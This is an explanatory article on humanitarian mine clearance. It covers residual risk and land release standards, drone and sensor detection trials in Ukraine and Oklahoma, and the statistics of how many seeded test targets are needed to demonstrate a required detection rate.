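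Independence is hard to achieve, though. If one of the 50 mines is a plastic type that neither tool can detect, that mine will remain however many times the machines cross the field. A second search by people, dogs or another machine, known as follow-on, is therefore most valuable when it uses a different physical principle from the first.

### What was in the ground to begin with

If the same system searches a hectare where the survey evidence suggests an average of only 0.1 mines, it leaves about 0.003 mines, or one for every 370 such hectares. That is 500 times fewer than it leaves in the 50-mine hectare, with the same miss rate. By comparison, raising the detection rate from 98% to 99% in the 50-mine hectare would cut the remaining mines only from 1.3 to about 0.8.

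Prior evidence therefore matters as much as the machine, and it also determines whether the machine should be used at all. Only a small proportion of the land that programmes target for clearance usually turns out to be contaminated, and a better detector makes little difference on the rest. Better survey can keep teams away from much of that uncontaminated land. GICHD describes land release as a way to define contaminated areas better and make clearance more efficient.

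Nobody measures the figure of 0.1 directly. A survey team might estimate it from the number of mines found on similar land nearby, adjusted for local testimony and military records. If the true figure is one mine per hectare, ten times as many mines will remain as expected, and testing the machine will not reveal the mistake. An authority should ask an operator to justify the density estimate at least as carefully as the detection rate.

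Very different sets of fields can also have the same average. If one hectare in ten holds a single stray mine, or one hectare in 500 holds a row of 50, the average is 0.1 mines per hectare. In the second case, nearly all of the danger left after the search is in one field, so the average understates the risk to whoever farms it. But the machine would also have found about 49 mines there, which is overwhelming evidence that the field was in the wrong class.

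A clearance requirement should specify what happens when new information comes in during the work. Lebanon's mine action centre (LMAC) states in its *Clearance Requirements* (2023) that the area's designation should then change, and that its boundaries may have to expand, or may shrink if the centre agrees. A robot on a programmed route should therefore stop work at its first unexpected find until a person has looked at the map again.

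### How much effort is enough

The standards address the remaining risk through the concept of all reasonable effort. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* defines this as a minimum acceptable level of effort, reached when further work would be "unreasonable in relation to the results expected". The technical note is advisory, is not part of IMAS, and does not change treaty obligations. Article 4 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, quoted in Counter-IED Report's *Infrastructure and commercial projects*, requires each member state to clear and destroy the remnants in contaminated areas under its control within ten years.

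An authority can estimate the "results expected." On the hectare that held 50 mines, a second, independent search with the same performance would find about 1.3 more, so the extra effort is hard to call unreasonable. On land that was expected to hold 0.1 mines per hectare, a team would have to repeat the search on about 380 hectares to find one more mine. It could instead search a new hectare with 50 mines and find about 49 of them. Sending the team there means accepting a small remaining risk in one village in order to remove a much larger risk in another.

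The note offers examples of criteria that a country might adopt. An authority might cancel land that people have cultivated for three years to a depth of 10 centimetres, if at least two key informants as well as the landowner confirm it. Construction work to a depth of one metre over three months, without an accident, might also be enough. Its examples for reducing land after technical survey involve more equipment:

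- a tiller covers the whole area, and another clearance method then covers all of it again;
- deminers search at least 25% of the area by hand;
- one mine detection dog searches the whole area.

None of these examples covers a drone or a robot with a trained detection model, so an authority that wants to use one has to write its own criterion. The tiller example is a sensible starting point because it combines full coverage by a machine with full follow-on. An operator that wants less follow-on should have to show what evidence replaces it.

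None of this produces a universal figure for tolerable risk. The Norwegian test, that mines should no longer be the leading cause of death, is easy to understand but lenient in a district with many other causes of death. Looking at a whole programme makes the choice more concrete. A residual rate of 0.003 mines per hectare seems negligible in one field, but over 10,000 hectares it leaves about 27 mines, each of which may eventually injure someone. The authority can set a stricter figure for a school playground than for a forest if it can control how people use the land later.

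Authorities should also agree the clearance figure with operators, local authorities and the communities who will live with it, as *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* recommends. The note also recommends recording the evidence behind each decision, which matters if a court later has to decide who is liable for an accident. Ordnance may remain after clearance because of human error, because equipment could not detect it, because a landslide moved it, or because nobody asked the women who knew where it was. A country therefore needs a permanent team that can respond when someone finds an item. According to the note, a country that does not plan for one has not made reasonable effort.

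### The 2026 land release standard

A new edition of IMAS 07.11, the land release standard, has changed what machines may contribute to these decisions. It was adopted in January 2026 and was the first major revision since 2008, according to UNMAS's *One Humanity* (2026), the summary of the April meeting in Geneva. It merges the old 07.11 and the old IMAS 07.10, a guide to managing land release, into a simpler standard.

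Under the earlier definitions, the type of activity determined whether land counted as cancelled, reduced or cleared. Angela De Santis of Fondation Suisse de Déminage, who served on the technical working group for the new standard, called removing this link the standard's most important change. Authorities now release land when the evidence meets national criteria, whichever activity produced it. The strength of the evidence and whether independent sources agree matter more than the order in which teams did the work.

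The new edition also recognises that remote sensing can serve the purpose of technical survey "when properly trialed", in the words of UNMAS. Drones may now gather evidence that once required somebody to enter suspected ground, and that evidence can count towards releasing the land.

Much depends on what an authority accepts as a proper trial. Finding surface mines in short, dry grass does not show that a drone can find them among shrubs, let alone under the soil. The reasonable reading is that the trial must include the ordnance, depths, soil and vegetation of the land to be cleared, but each authority will have to write that into its own criteria. One participant at the meeting said the standards for technical survey, non-technical survey and risk management were next in line for revision, which may eventually bring more guidance.

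HALO's James Cowan welcomed the new standard as "a permission structure" for cancelling land that does not need clearance and putting evidence before fear. Humanity & Inclusion, another charity, argued that the sector now had to trust the decisions the standards allow. They have a point, since most of the land programmes marked for clearance has turned out to hold no ordnance.

Fadi Alsaleh, director of Syria's new mine action centre, saw the main difficulty as balancing the pressure to speed up clearance against the requirement for evidence. A UNICEF official reported more than 2,100 casualties in Syria since 8 December 2024, and said that people were returning with no knowledge of the contamination. Speed is therefore urgent, but some of the best evidence for cancelling land is missing, because people who have been away for years cannot confirm that they ploughed a field safely. An authority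 in that position may be tempted to accept a drone map that shows no hazards in place of farmers' testimony.

Campaigners have objected for years to partial clearance. In *We Can Only Be “Mine Safe” When We Are “Mine Free”*, Tamar Gabelnick of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) argued that states must clear all mined areas, and rejected the idea that a country could call itself "mine safe" after clearing only those that posed an immediate threat. The campaign also "strongly supports" appropriate land release methods, according to ICBL's *Clear mines*. These positions are consistent because cancelling land that never had a minefield does not leave a known one in place.

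The dispute is mostly about how strong the evidence must be that land is free of mines. Cowan's argument is convincing for a field that a family has ploughed for years without an accident, but much weaker where the main evidence is that a machine found nothing. Lebanon's *Guide for Land Release* (LMAC, 2023) puts the safety of the land's users and of mine action workers first, and efficiency second. A machine that saves money but misses more mines would conflict with those priorities, although one that frees teams to reach a dangerous village sooner might not.

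### One machine, several requirements

A machine may be reliable enough for survey but far too unreliable for clearance. A drone that only points out visible ordnance during survey can miss many items and still be useful. If operators also treat a lack of detections as evidence for cancelling land, the drone needs a demonstrated detection rate for every type of ordnance that might be there.

In technical survey, the machine has to determine whether a minefield exists, which it can often do without finding every mine. Suppose it detects 60% of mines and its lanes cross ten of them. The chance that it misses all ten is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 10,000. For the same reason, international guidance on technical survey has accepted that a flail may miss some mines and still provide useful information. But if the lanes cross only one mine, the chance of missing it is 40%, and if the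 sensor cannot detect that type of mine, the machine will miss every one. The requirement for technical survey therefore has to include the lane spacing and the smallest group of mines that the search must reveal.

In final clearance, the same 60% detection rate would leave 20 of 50 mines in the ground. Each mine matters individually at this stage, and each of the three factors in the formula needs a minimum value.

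| Use of the machine | Decision that depends on it | What the requirement should specify |
|---|---|---|
| Survey support: marks show where ordnance is | Where to send a team | Accuracy of positions; share of marks that are real ordnance |
| Survey support: lack of marks counts as evidence | Whether to cancel land | Detection rate for each type and ground condition; other evidence that must agree |
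| Technical survey | Whether to reduce land or send it for clearance | Lane spacing; chance of finding the smallest expected group of mines |
| Final clearance | Whether to hand land over for use | Coverage, detection and response for each type, to full depth; follow-on |

A requirement for the wheat field beside the village, where technical survey found a row of mines in the northern two and a half hectares, might look like this (the figures are illustrative). The machine must leave no gap wider than five centimetres between passes and must map everything it could not reach. It must detect at least 98% of each expected mine type, down to 30 centimetres below the original surface, in both wet and dry soil. Staff must correctly investigate at least 99.5% of its detections, and deminers must then search the whole area again with a different kind of sensor. If anyone finds a mine outside the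 mapped row, work stops, and the authority reconsiders its decision to release the three and a half hectares to the south.

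## Measuring detection on a seeded test field

Since nobody knows how many mines a real field holds, testers measure detection on a seeded test field, where they have placed inert ordnance at recorded positions and depths. The system searches the field, and the testers compare its reports with their records. The detection probability is the share of targets that the system reports. The false alarm rate is the number of reports per unit area that don't match a target.

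The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published a detailed test procedure for handheld metal detectors as workshop agreement CWA 14747, *Humanitarian Mine Action* (2003). Manufacturers, researchers and demining organisations from 14 countries helped to write it because earlier trials had used such different methods that buyers could not compare the results. It is an agreement between interested parties and has never been an official European standard. Its present status is unclear, because Estonia's standards body lists it as withdrawn since March 2016 while the British one lists it as current. The agreement does not cover drones or robots, but most of its steps make sense for any sensor used to find buried objects.

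### Preparing the ground

The targets should match the mines that survey teams expect to find. Testers can use real mines with the explosive removed, but making a mine safe can also remove or shift the metal parts that a detector responds to, so a copy with the same metal in the same places may be a better target. Either may be easier to find than a mine buried for ten years, because rust weakens the signal from steel. CEN lets testers simulate the worst case by altering the part that corrodes or leaving it out.

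A replica mine that suits one sensor may be useless for another. A radar trial needs a replica with a realistic casing, and an inert mine cannot test magnetic resonance because it contains no explosive.

CEN's standard depths are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 centimetres, measured to the top of the target, with 13 centimetres as an option and 30 for large anti-tank mines. A test needs at least seven identical targets of each type at the same depth, and at least 28 targets in total in each soil. Proving a detection rate as high as 98% takes many more. Some targets should lie deeper than the detector is likely to reach, so that the results show the depth at which detection fails.

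Testers then describe the soil. For metal detectors, the most important properties are its electrical conductivity and its magnetic susceptibility, which is how strongly a magnetic field magnetises it. CEN asks for at least one measurement per quarter of a square metre, along with the moisture in the top 20 centimetres, and for new measurements after rain. It sorts soils into four classes by susceptibility, from "neutral" to "very severe", but warns that the classes are rough. A soil with a lower reading can disturb a detector more than one with a higher reading, because many detectors react to how susceptibility changes with frequency. The safest choice for a trial is the most difficult soil in the area to be cleared. A second part, CEN's *Humanitarian mine action* (2008), helps testers recognise soils that cause trouble for metal detectors and for instruments that combine a metal detector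 with radar.

Next, the testers remove every other piece of metal they can find. They leave magnetic stones in place, because a detector that responds to them here will also do so in the minefield. Removing the scrap makes scoring simpler, but the measured false alarm rate then excludes alarms caused by scrap. CEN makes testing whether a detector can reject scrap optional. That test is essential for a robot like NEO-1, whose software can screen out small metal debris. The testers should bury recorded pieces of scrap among the mines to see whether the software screens out scrap, mines or both.

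The ground also needs time to settle. A freshly dug hole has looser soil, dead plants and a different temperature from its surroundings, so a camera may detect the hole even if it could not detect the mine. For metal detectors, CEN considers it enough to rake the surface and check it every day for new traces. Tests of drones with cameras or thermal sensors need to wait weeks or months after the digging. Testers can also dig and refill empty control holes to check whether the system is detecting the digging.

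### Running the trial blind

Before the trial, operators practise in a separate area with known targets and a patch of clean soil. They set the detector to the highest sensitivity at which the soil alone causes no alarm, and the testers record the settings. If software interprets the signals, the testers should also record its version and thresholds, since a later update could change the result.

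In a blind test, neither the system nor its operator knows where the targets are. CEN requires at least three operators, and preferably six, for each type of detector. Each operator must search every lane at least twice, reversing direction on each pass to make positions harder to memorise, and may not watch the others. Operators place a plastic marker wherever they hear a signal, and the test staff measure its position. At the end, the staff dig up the targets to check that their recorded positions were correct.

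Much of a drone's detection happens after the flight, when software and analysts process the data. The trial stays blind only if the team submits its final map before seeing the target positions. A developer who adjusts a threshold after seeing them is using the test field as training data.

### How close is close enough

A marker seldom lands exactly on the mine, so testers need a rule for deciding which markers count as detections. CEN draws a circle around each target, with a radius of half the width of its metal parts plus 10 centimetres. For a metal mine 30 centimetres across, the radius is 25 centimetres. Markers inside a circle count as detections, and any others are false alarms.

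A larger circle improves both scores at once, because some false alarms fall inside it by luck. They then count as detections and disappear from the false alarm total. If false alarms are scattered at random with an average density of λ per square metre, the chance that at least one falls within a distance r of a given target is

chance of a lucky hit = 1 − e^(−λπr²)

Suppose a system gives one false alarm for every two square metres. The chance that at least one false alarm falls within the detection radius of a given mine is about 3.5% for a radius of 15 centimetres, 32% for 50 centimetres and 79% for one metre. A device that placed its marks at random at this rate could therefore be credited with detecting 79% of the mines in a trial that used a one-metre radius. With a radius of 50 centimetres, a system that really finds 60% of the mines would score about 73%.

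Drone maps often have larger position errors than hand-placed markers, so their makers have a reason to ask for a wider circle. A wider circle is acceptable if the deminers who follow up each report will search all of it. The authority should fix the radius on this basis before the trial, and also ask for results at two or three smaller radii. If the detection rate drops steeply as the circle shrinks, either the reported positions are inaccurate or many of the hits were luck.

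### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

Most detectors have a threshold that the operator or the software can adjust to trade misses against false alarms. The table gives invented results for one detector at three settings, on a hectare with 50 mines, assuming each false alarm takes ten minutes to investigate.

| Sensitivity | Detection probability | False alarms per m² | Mines missed | Hours spent on false alarms |
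|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 96% | 0.50 | 2 | 833 |
| Medium | 90% | 0.10 | 5 | 167 |
| Low | 70% | 0.02 | 15 | 33 |

Moving from low to medium finds ten more mines for 134 extra hours of work. Moving from medium to high finds three more for 666 extra hours, or more than 200 hours per mine. Engineers plot such results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection probability on the vertical axis. Changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve. A better sensor has a higher curve because it finds more mines for the same number of false alarms.

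A brochure that gives only a detection rate leaves out the false alarm rate. Both are needed because a detector that sounds continuously finds 100% of the mines. Two detectors can be compared only at the same false alarm rate, or over the whole curve of detection rate against false alarm rate.

The detector's sensitivity in the trial must also match its sensitivity in the field. CEN's procedure uses the highest sensitivity that the soil allows, but some teams lower it so that the detector still responds to the expected mines but not to most of the scrap. Gaal (2007) warns in *Trial Design for Testing and Evaluation in Humanitarian Mine Clearance* that this carries risks. A trial at the highest sensitivity also doesn't show how the detector performs at the setting those teams use.

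Manufacturers sometimes report the share of a system's marks that turned out to be real ordnance, but this figure depends heavily on how many targets the testers buried. On a test field with 143 targets in 250 square metres, about 84% of the marks made by a detector with the medium setting in the table would be real. On land with seven mines per hectare, roughly the worldwide average for cleared land, only about one mark in 160 would be real. False alarms per square metre are a much better guide to the amount of digging.

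### Sensor, ground and operator

Gaal wrote the 2007 work at Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing (BAM), which developed a model of why detection fails. It expresses the reliability of a detection system, R, as

R = f(IC, AP, HF)

IC is the intrinsic capability, or what the sensor's physics and basic technology allow it to do. AP stands for application factors, such as soil and weather, and HF for human factors. Intrinsic capability sets the upper limit, and the other two usually lower the result. BAM also uses the model for industrial inspection, and *A plenary view on the vigour of our NDE reliability models* describes the same upper limit for instruments that detect flaws in materials. The formula contains no numbers and cannot predict a detection rate, but it serves as a reminder of what a trial has to include.

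The three parts need different tests. Testers can measure intrinsic capability in a laboratory, for instance by finding the greatest height at which a detector still responds to a given target. Mueller, Gaal and colleagues (2004) explain in *ITEP Test Trials for Detection Reliability Assessment of Metal Detectors* that the human factor and some environmental effects need a statistical approach, which in practice means blind trials with several operators.

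Comparing the tests helps to locate a fault. If a detector responds to a mine in air but not in the soil, the ground is the problem. If it responds to a buried mine when the operator knows the location, but operators miss the mine in a blind trial, the cause is more likely to be how they move the detector or interpret its sound. In that case, training might help much more than a better sensor.

Mounting the sensor on a robot removes errors caused by an unsteady arm, but people still choose the threshold, plan the route and review the marks. If the manufacturer's best engineers do all three in a trial, they will get better results than the team that later uses the machine.

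Gaal tested the CEN procedure in four trials in Germany and Croatia in 2003 and 2005. Even the simple measurement of maximum detection height varied a great deal between operators and between setups of the same detector. Gaal concluded that a common procedure does not make results from different trials interchangeable, because weather, operators and other conditions change. Anyone choosing between two detectors should test both on the same ground at about the same time. Gaal's design rotates operators, detectors and lanes so that no detector gets all the skilled operators or the easiest soil.

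### The Ukrainian drone trial of May 2024

The United Nations Development Programme tested drones from seven organisations, four of them Ukrainian, in central Ukraine in May 2024. Crowther and Shepel, in *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine*, describe two test areas. One imitated a confirmed hazardous area and held 27 items in 1.44 hectares. The other imitated a suspected hazardous area and held six items in 5.75 hectares. All the items were real munitions without explosive, and a separate calibration area held four more. The low density was a strength because the drones had to search large stretches of empty ground, as they would in a real survey.

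Each team had two days. Faulty equipment, strong wind and wartime flight bans kept four of the seven teams from surveying the larger area. These interruptions are also a useful result, because any operator in Ukraine would face the same ones.

Only two teams found more than 55% of the targets across both areas. The table shows the published results for the smaller area. A dash means the article gives no figure.

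| Team | Sensors | Metal | Plastic | Surface | Buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation 7 | Cameras, magnetometer | 71% | 54% | – | 67% |
| Organisation 4 | Cameras | 57% | 62% | 78% | – |
| Organisation 5 | Cameras, magnetometer, electromagnetic scanner | 50% | – | – | 44% |

These percentages fit a field with 14 metal and 13 plastic items, of which 18 lay on the surface and nine were buried. Organisation 7's 67% would then be six of the nine buried items, and one more would have made it 78%. On the same count, organisation 4's cameras found 14 surface items and two buried ones. The buried items were most likely partly exposed, or the digging had left visible traces, because the rules of the test range had forced the organisers to lay everything only the day before. Crowther and Shepel say that some buried items were probably easy to see for this reason, and recommend waiting at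 least a week, and preferably a month or more, before testing. The results for buried items are therefore likely to be too high.

No team could reliably find buried plastic mines such as the PMN-2 antipersonnel mine. Together, the seven teams found every surface item and 60% of the buried ones, but these combined figures don't show what an operator would get from hiring one drone company. One team, with the help of image-recognition software, found the only PFM-1, a small scatterable mine, in the larger area. This was impressive, but a single mine is not enough to establish a detection rate.

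Scrap metal on the range interfered with the calculation of false alarms, and the article gives no false alarm rates. It also does not state how close a report had to be to an item to count as a detection. Without the false alarm rates and this distance, nobody can place the teams on a trade-off curve or tell how much luck contributed to their results. Crowther and Shepel call the detection rates high and conclude that the sensors could help teams to target clearance. That is reasonable for choosing where deminers should start, but not for cancelling land, since even the best team for metal items apparently missed four of 14. The results apply to 2024 systems, so a drone sold today needs its own trial.

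### Nine kinds of sensor on one field in Oklahoma

Crowther and Shepel wanted a permanent test site, where more items could stay in the ground. *An Accessible Seeded Field for Humanitarian Mine Action Research* describes one that Baur, Steinberg and colleagues set up in 2023 at an explosives range in Pawnee, Oklahoma. They buried 143 items in a grid, at depths from the surface to 20 centimetres. The items include mines, grenades, projectiles and improvised devices, as well as scrap and control holes. In one row, five nearly identical grenades lie at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres, so that researchers can see how a signal fades with depth. The team first buried everything in March and moved it to a permanent plot nearby that June.

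*A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026), by Baur and colleagues, compares 34 sets of data from nine kinds of sensor on this site. The main detection rates were:

| Target | Sensor | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Items on the surface | Colour camera on a drone | 94.8% |
| Buried, containing iron or steel | Handheld induction detectors; magnetometry | Over 95% |
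| Buried plastic | Handheld induction detectors; magnetometry | Under 10% |
| Buried plastic | Ground-penetrating radar on a cart | 55.6% |
| Buried plastic | Ground-penetrating radar on a drone | 18.2% |

No sensor in this comparison would meet a 98% requirement for buried plastic mines. Only radar detected more than a few of them, and even on a cart it missed almost half. In *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, a 2025 dissertation on the same test field, Baur concluded that colour cameras on drones were best for surface items and that the handheld metal detector was still the most effective for buried ones.

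Using the same items makes this comparison fairer than one based on manufacturers' claims, but conditions still varied. The Demining Research Community, the non-profit behind the field, published a catalogue with the data that lists the cart radar at the first plot, where the items had been in the ground for three months. The drone radar, a different model, flew at the permanent plot in the week the items were reburied. Flying half a metre above the ground probably explains much of the gap between 55.6% and 18.2%, but the comparison cannot show how much.

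*Viability of Substituting Handheld Metal Detectors with UAV-Based Systems* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and Brinkley, 2024) tested a metal detector designed for drones. Researchers carried it across the field at a height of 30 centimetres instead of flying it, because it was too heavy for the team's drone and its mount was missing. The test therefore did not expose the sensor to the vibration, wind and changes in height that occur in flight.

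The trials also were not blind in CEN's sense. The items lie in a regular grid, and the builders marked their positions on the permanent plot with wooden sticks. According to the catalogue, the handheld readings came from Anthony Brinkley, a former navy disposal specialist who had helped create the field. An operator who knows that the next target is one metre ahead will listen more carefully there. The rates above 95% therefore reflect what the sensor can do more than what a deminer would find in unknown ground. The rates for buried plastic are more worrying, because knowing the layout should have helped there too.

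The builders recorded depth to the centre of each item, while CEN and Cambodia's clearance standard measure to the top. If a mine 10 centimetres thick has its centre at 12 centimetres, its top is 7 centimetres down. An authority that requires clearance to 13 centimetres would have to convert the recorded depths before using them.

### Grading how identifiable a detection is

A beep from a metal detector and a sharp photograph of a mortar bomb both count as one detection, but they tell a deminer very different things. Baur and Nitsche proposed a scale for this difference, the AIU index, in *A False-Positive-Centric Framework for Object Detection Disambiguation* (2025). It has three levels:

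- an anomaly (A) differs from its surroundings in shape, pattern, colour or temperature;
- an identifiable anomaly (I) also has a shape, size or feature typical of the target;
- a unique identifiable anomaly (U) is hard to confuse with anything else.

A mortar bomb can reach the top level even in a fairly coarse image, but the PMN-1, a short black cylinder that looks like a hockey puck from above, may never reach it. False alarms should be less frequent at higher levels, although the index does not measure them.

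Baur and Nitsche graded the visible surface items in 12 sets of drone images from the Oklahoma field. Each percentage is the share of those items graded at that level or higher.

| Images | Items graded | Anomaly | Identifiable | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 382 | 100% | 96.6% | 47.6% |
| Thermal | 247 | 96.0% | 26.3% | 1.6% |
| Multispectral | 120 | 83.3% | 42.5% | 0% |

This is another form of the trade-off curve. An analyst who follows up every warm spot in the thermal images could find 96% of these items, but would also follow up many warm stones. One who follows up only spots with the shape of a mine would find 26%. A supplier could truthfully advertise either number. Baur and Nitsche suggest that analysts might discard plain anomalies, send a team to identifiable ones and accept unique ones as confirmed. That would be unsafe for cancelling land, because analysts would discard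 almost three-quarters of the items in the thermal images.

The researchers judged what they could see at each known position and left out items that soil or plants had completely covered, so the percentages are not detection probabilities in CEN's sense. An analyst searching a whole field without a map will miss some clearly visible objects. The grades also depend on the judgement and experience of whoever assigns them. The 2026 comparison uses the same index, so similar caution probably applies to its 94.8% for surface items.

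The index is more immediately useful for planning flights. In the colour images, every item was identifiable once it covered about 125 pixels, and 90% were identifiable at 54 pixels. Baur and Nitsche calculate that a common survey drone, the DJI Mavic 3E, can fly at up to 80.7 metres and still capture a mine with an area of 250 square centimetres at 54 pixels. A mine with a quarter of that area has half the width, so the drone would have to fly no higher than about 40 metres. These heights assume a sharp image and a mine in full view. Baur's dissertation includes a model that uses a drone's map of surface heights to estimate how many items an image detector will miss because plants hide them. An operator who proposes to survey the wheat field in June should be able to show that estimate for standing wheat, and may find it better to wait until after the harvest.

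## Working out how many targets a test needs

The requirement for the wheat field sets a detection rate of at least 98% for each expected mine type. A trial gives the share of buried targets that the system found, which Yvinec calls the hit ratio in *Testing and Evaluating Results of Research in Mine Action*. Testers have to estimate the detection rate from this ratio, and with few targets the estimate can be badly wrong. A detector that finds only 80% of mines still has a one in five chance of finding every mine in a group of seven, the smallest group that CEN's *CWA 14747* (2003) allows.

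### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a system detects each target with probability p, and the result on one target does not affect the next. The chance that it finds all n targets is then pⁿ. A system with a detection probability of 90% would find ten out of ten in 35% of trials, so a perfect score on ten targets is weak evidence that it is any better than that. With 29 targets, the chance of a perfect score falls to 4.7%. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of being fooled in this way and call the result "95% confidence". The rule for a test without misses is therefore

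pⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

The table applies it to several requirements. The last column shows how many targets the test needs if the rules allow one miss.

| Detection probability to demonstrate | Targets, no misses | Targets, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.6% | 748 | 1,185 |

For high detection rates, dividing three by the permitted miss rate gives nearly the same answer as the rule (3 / 0.02 = 150).

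The same formula can be rearranged to give the detection probability that a perfect score on n targets supports: 0.05 to the power 1/n. A perfect score on 25 targets, the number in one acceptance test for demining machines, supports 88.7%. A perfect score on 27 targets, the number in the smaller UNDP test area, supports 89.5%, and one on 150 supports about 98%. The British Army's 2026 drone trial used "dozens" of replica mines and other ordnance, according to Army Recognition. Even if the drone had found all of 60 targets, the result would support only 95%.

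"95% confidence" means that a machine below the requirement would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that a machine has a 95% chance of being good enough. Suppliers can make a result look better by choosing which confidence level to quote. Gasser and Thomas (2000) showed in *The Problem of Evaluating the Performance of Landmine Detection Systems* that a perfect score on 59 mines supports a detection probability of 97% at 85% confidence, 95% at 95% confidence, or 85% at practically 100% confidence. They proposed always quoting the point where the detection probability and the confidence level are equal. For the old UN standard of 99.6%, that would take 1,378 mines without a miss, which they called "completely unrealistic". Their proposal is useful for comparing prototypes, but an authority can avoid the problem more simply by fixing the confidence level before the trial.

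### Allowing for misses

When the rules permit one miss, the test must also count the ways in which a poor machine could miss exactly one target:

pⁿ + n pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p) ≤ 0.05

For 99.6%, this raises the number of targets from 748 to 1,185. The authority has to choose between the two tests in advance. If a supplier misses one of 748 targets and is then allowed to continue to 1,185, it has two chances to pass, and the risk of approving a poor machine rises above 5%.

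Repeating a whole trial has a larger effect. A machine with a detection probability of 90% has a 4.7% chance of a perfect score on 29 targets, but if its maker runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one perfect score is 38%. An authority should therefore ask for the results of every trial of the machine, including abandoned ones.

Tests that allow no misses also often fail good machines. The next table shows three tests of the 98% requirement. Each has at most a 5% chance of passing a machine that detects exactly 98% of mines, but their chances of passing a machine that detects 99.5% are very different.

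| Misses allowed | Targets | Chance that a 99.5% machine passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% |

The people who will walk on the land have the same protection in all three cases. The extra targets mainly benefit the manufacturer and the programme. Without them, a good machine would fail the test more than half the time, and the programme would lose it. The manufacturer might reasonably be asked to pay for the extra targets.

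### Confidence limits for an imperfect score

Most trials end with some misses that nobody planned for. The usual method is then to calculate exact binomial limits. The lower limit is the detection probability at which a score at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. For y detections among n targets, it is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed from k = y to n

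where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k targets from n. The upper limit is the probability at which a score as bad or worse would occur 2.5% of the time. Ordinary spreadsheets can calculate both.

Yvinec describes a trial of the ADE 651, a hand-held antenna sold as a detector of explosives and drugs. Belgium's Royal Military Academy tested it in 2010 with 66 samples, 26 of which contained cannabis. Neither the operator nor the person who carried the samples knew which samples contained the drug. The operator detected it in ten of the 26, a hit ratio of 38%, with exact confidence limits of 20% and 59%. Even the upper limit is far too low for a detector. The operator also reported drugs in 14 of the 40 samples that held only paper (35%), so the device did about as well as guessing.

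Small trials of real sensors give similarly wide limits. The best UNDP team appears from its percentages to have found six of nine buried items, in which case its detection probability for such items could be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

An authority that sets a minimum needs only the lower limit, so it can put the whole 5% risk there, as in the zero-miss rule. Under this one-sided method, 98 detections out of 100 support a detection probability of at least 93.8%, not 98%. Gaal used two-sided limits, with 2.5% at each end. These are stricter at the lower end, so a perfect score on 25 targets supports 86.3% instead of 88.7%, and demonstrating 98% with no misses takes 183 targets instead of 149. Either method is sound, but the test plan has to state which one it uses.

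A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. In Germany in 2003, Gaal ran two trials on the same lanes, and gave the operators longer training and a lighter workload in the second. Under the conditions common to both trials, the detection rate rose from 84% to 90%, while the confidence interval was only about three percentage points wide. A narrow interval therefore does not show that a less well-trained team will get the same result.

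### A sample for each mine, depth and soil

Since the requirement sets a minimum for each mine type, each type also needs enough targets of its own. If a robot finds all 90 metal mines and eight of the ten plastic ones in a trial, it scores 98% overall, but eight out of ten supports a detection probability of only 49% for plastic mines.

Gaal's trials show how large the differences can be. The PMA-2 is a small plastic mine with very little metal. In Croatian bauxite soil, three of the four metal detectors found only about half of these mines at a depth of seven centimetres, and the fourth found fewer than half at any depth. In another trial, the detectors found nearly all the PMN mines, which contain more metal, down to 20 centimetres, even in sand mixed with magnetite. Gaal made the trials difficult on purpose and expected higher rates in real minefields. Even so, an average over the two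 mines would overstate the detection rate for the PMA-2 and understate it for the PMN.

Using a separate sample for each combination of conditions quickly increases the number of targets needed. Three mine types at two depths in two soils make 12 groups, which require 1,788 targets at 149 per group. If a machine has to pass in every group, the risk of approving one that falls short in at least one group is still at most 5%. But even a machine with a 99.9% chance of detecting each target would have only a 17% chance of getting through all 12 groups without a miss.

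Testers can use fewer targets by putting most of them into the hardest combination of mine, depth and soil. CEN requires open tests, in which the operator knows where the targets are, before the blind ones. Testers can use the open tests to find which combination gives the weakest signal, then bury 149 targets in that combination and a few dozen in the others as a check. This assumes that they have ranked the combinations correctly. On a robot with both radar and a metal detector, the hardest mine for one sensor may be easy for the other, so testers have to rank the combinations by how well the whole system detects them.

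Tests under some conditions can share targets. For example, the same 149 mines can be used in dry soil and again after rain, because each test produces its own 149 results. The operators must not learn the mines' positions between tests.

### Passes over the same mine

Repeated passes over the same mine don't count as separate targets, though testers may be tempted to rely on them because another pass costs much less than another burial. When six operators each search a lane twice, as in CEN's procedure, seven mines produce 84 results. If all 84 were detections and each counted as a separate target, they would support a detection probability of 96.5%. Seven mines found without a miss support only 65%.

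An example from Gasser and Thomas shows why repeated passes over the same mine are not independent. The Yugoslav TMA-4 anti-tank mine came with an optional steel disc that made it easy to find again. A metal detector will find every correctly laid mine that has its disc and none that lacks one. If four mines in a crate of 1,000 lack discs, the detection probability for the crate is 99.6%. Passing over one mine with a disc a hundred times produces a hundred detections but no information about how many mines lack discs, which only testing other mines from the crate can provide.

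Real passes usually fall between these extremes. With m mines and k passes over each, statisticians estimate the number of independent results as

m k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between passes over the same mine, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. With seven mines, 12 passes and a correlation of 0.5, the 84 results give about as much information as 13 independent results. *Experiment design for measuring the probability of detection in remote sensing* (Torrione, Collins and Morton, 2014) derives a formula for the value of another pass compared with a new target, so that testers can get the most information for their budget. Repeated passes are still useful for measuring how much operators differ and for comparing detectors that all search for the same mines.

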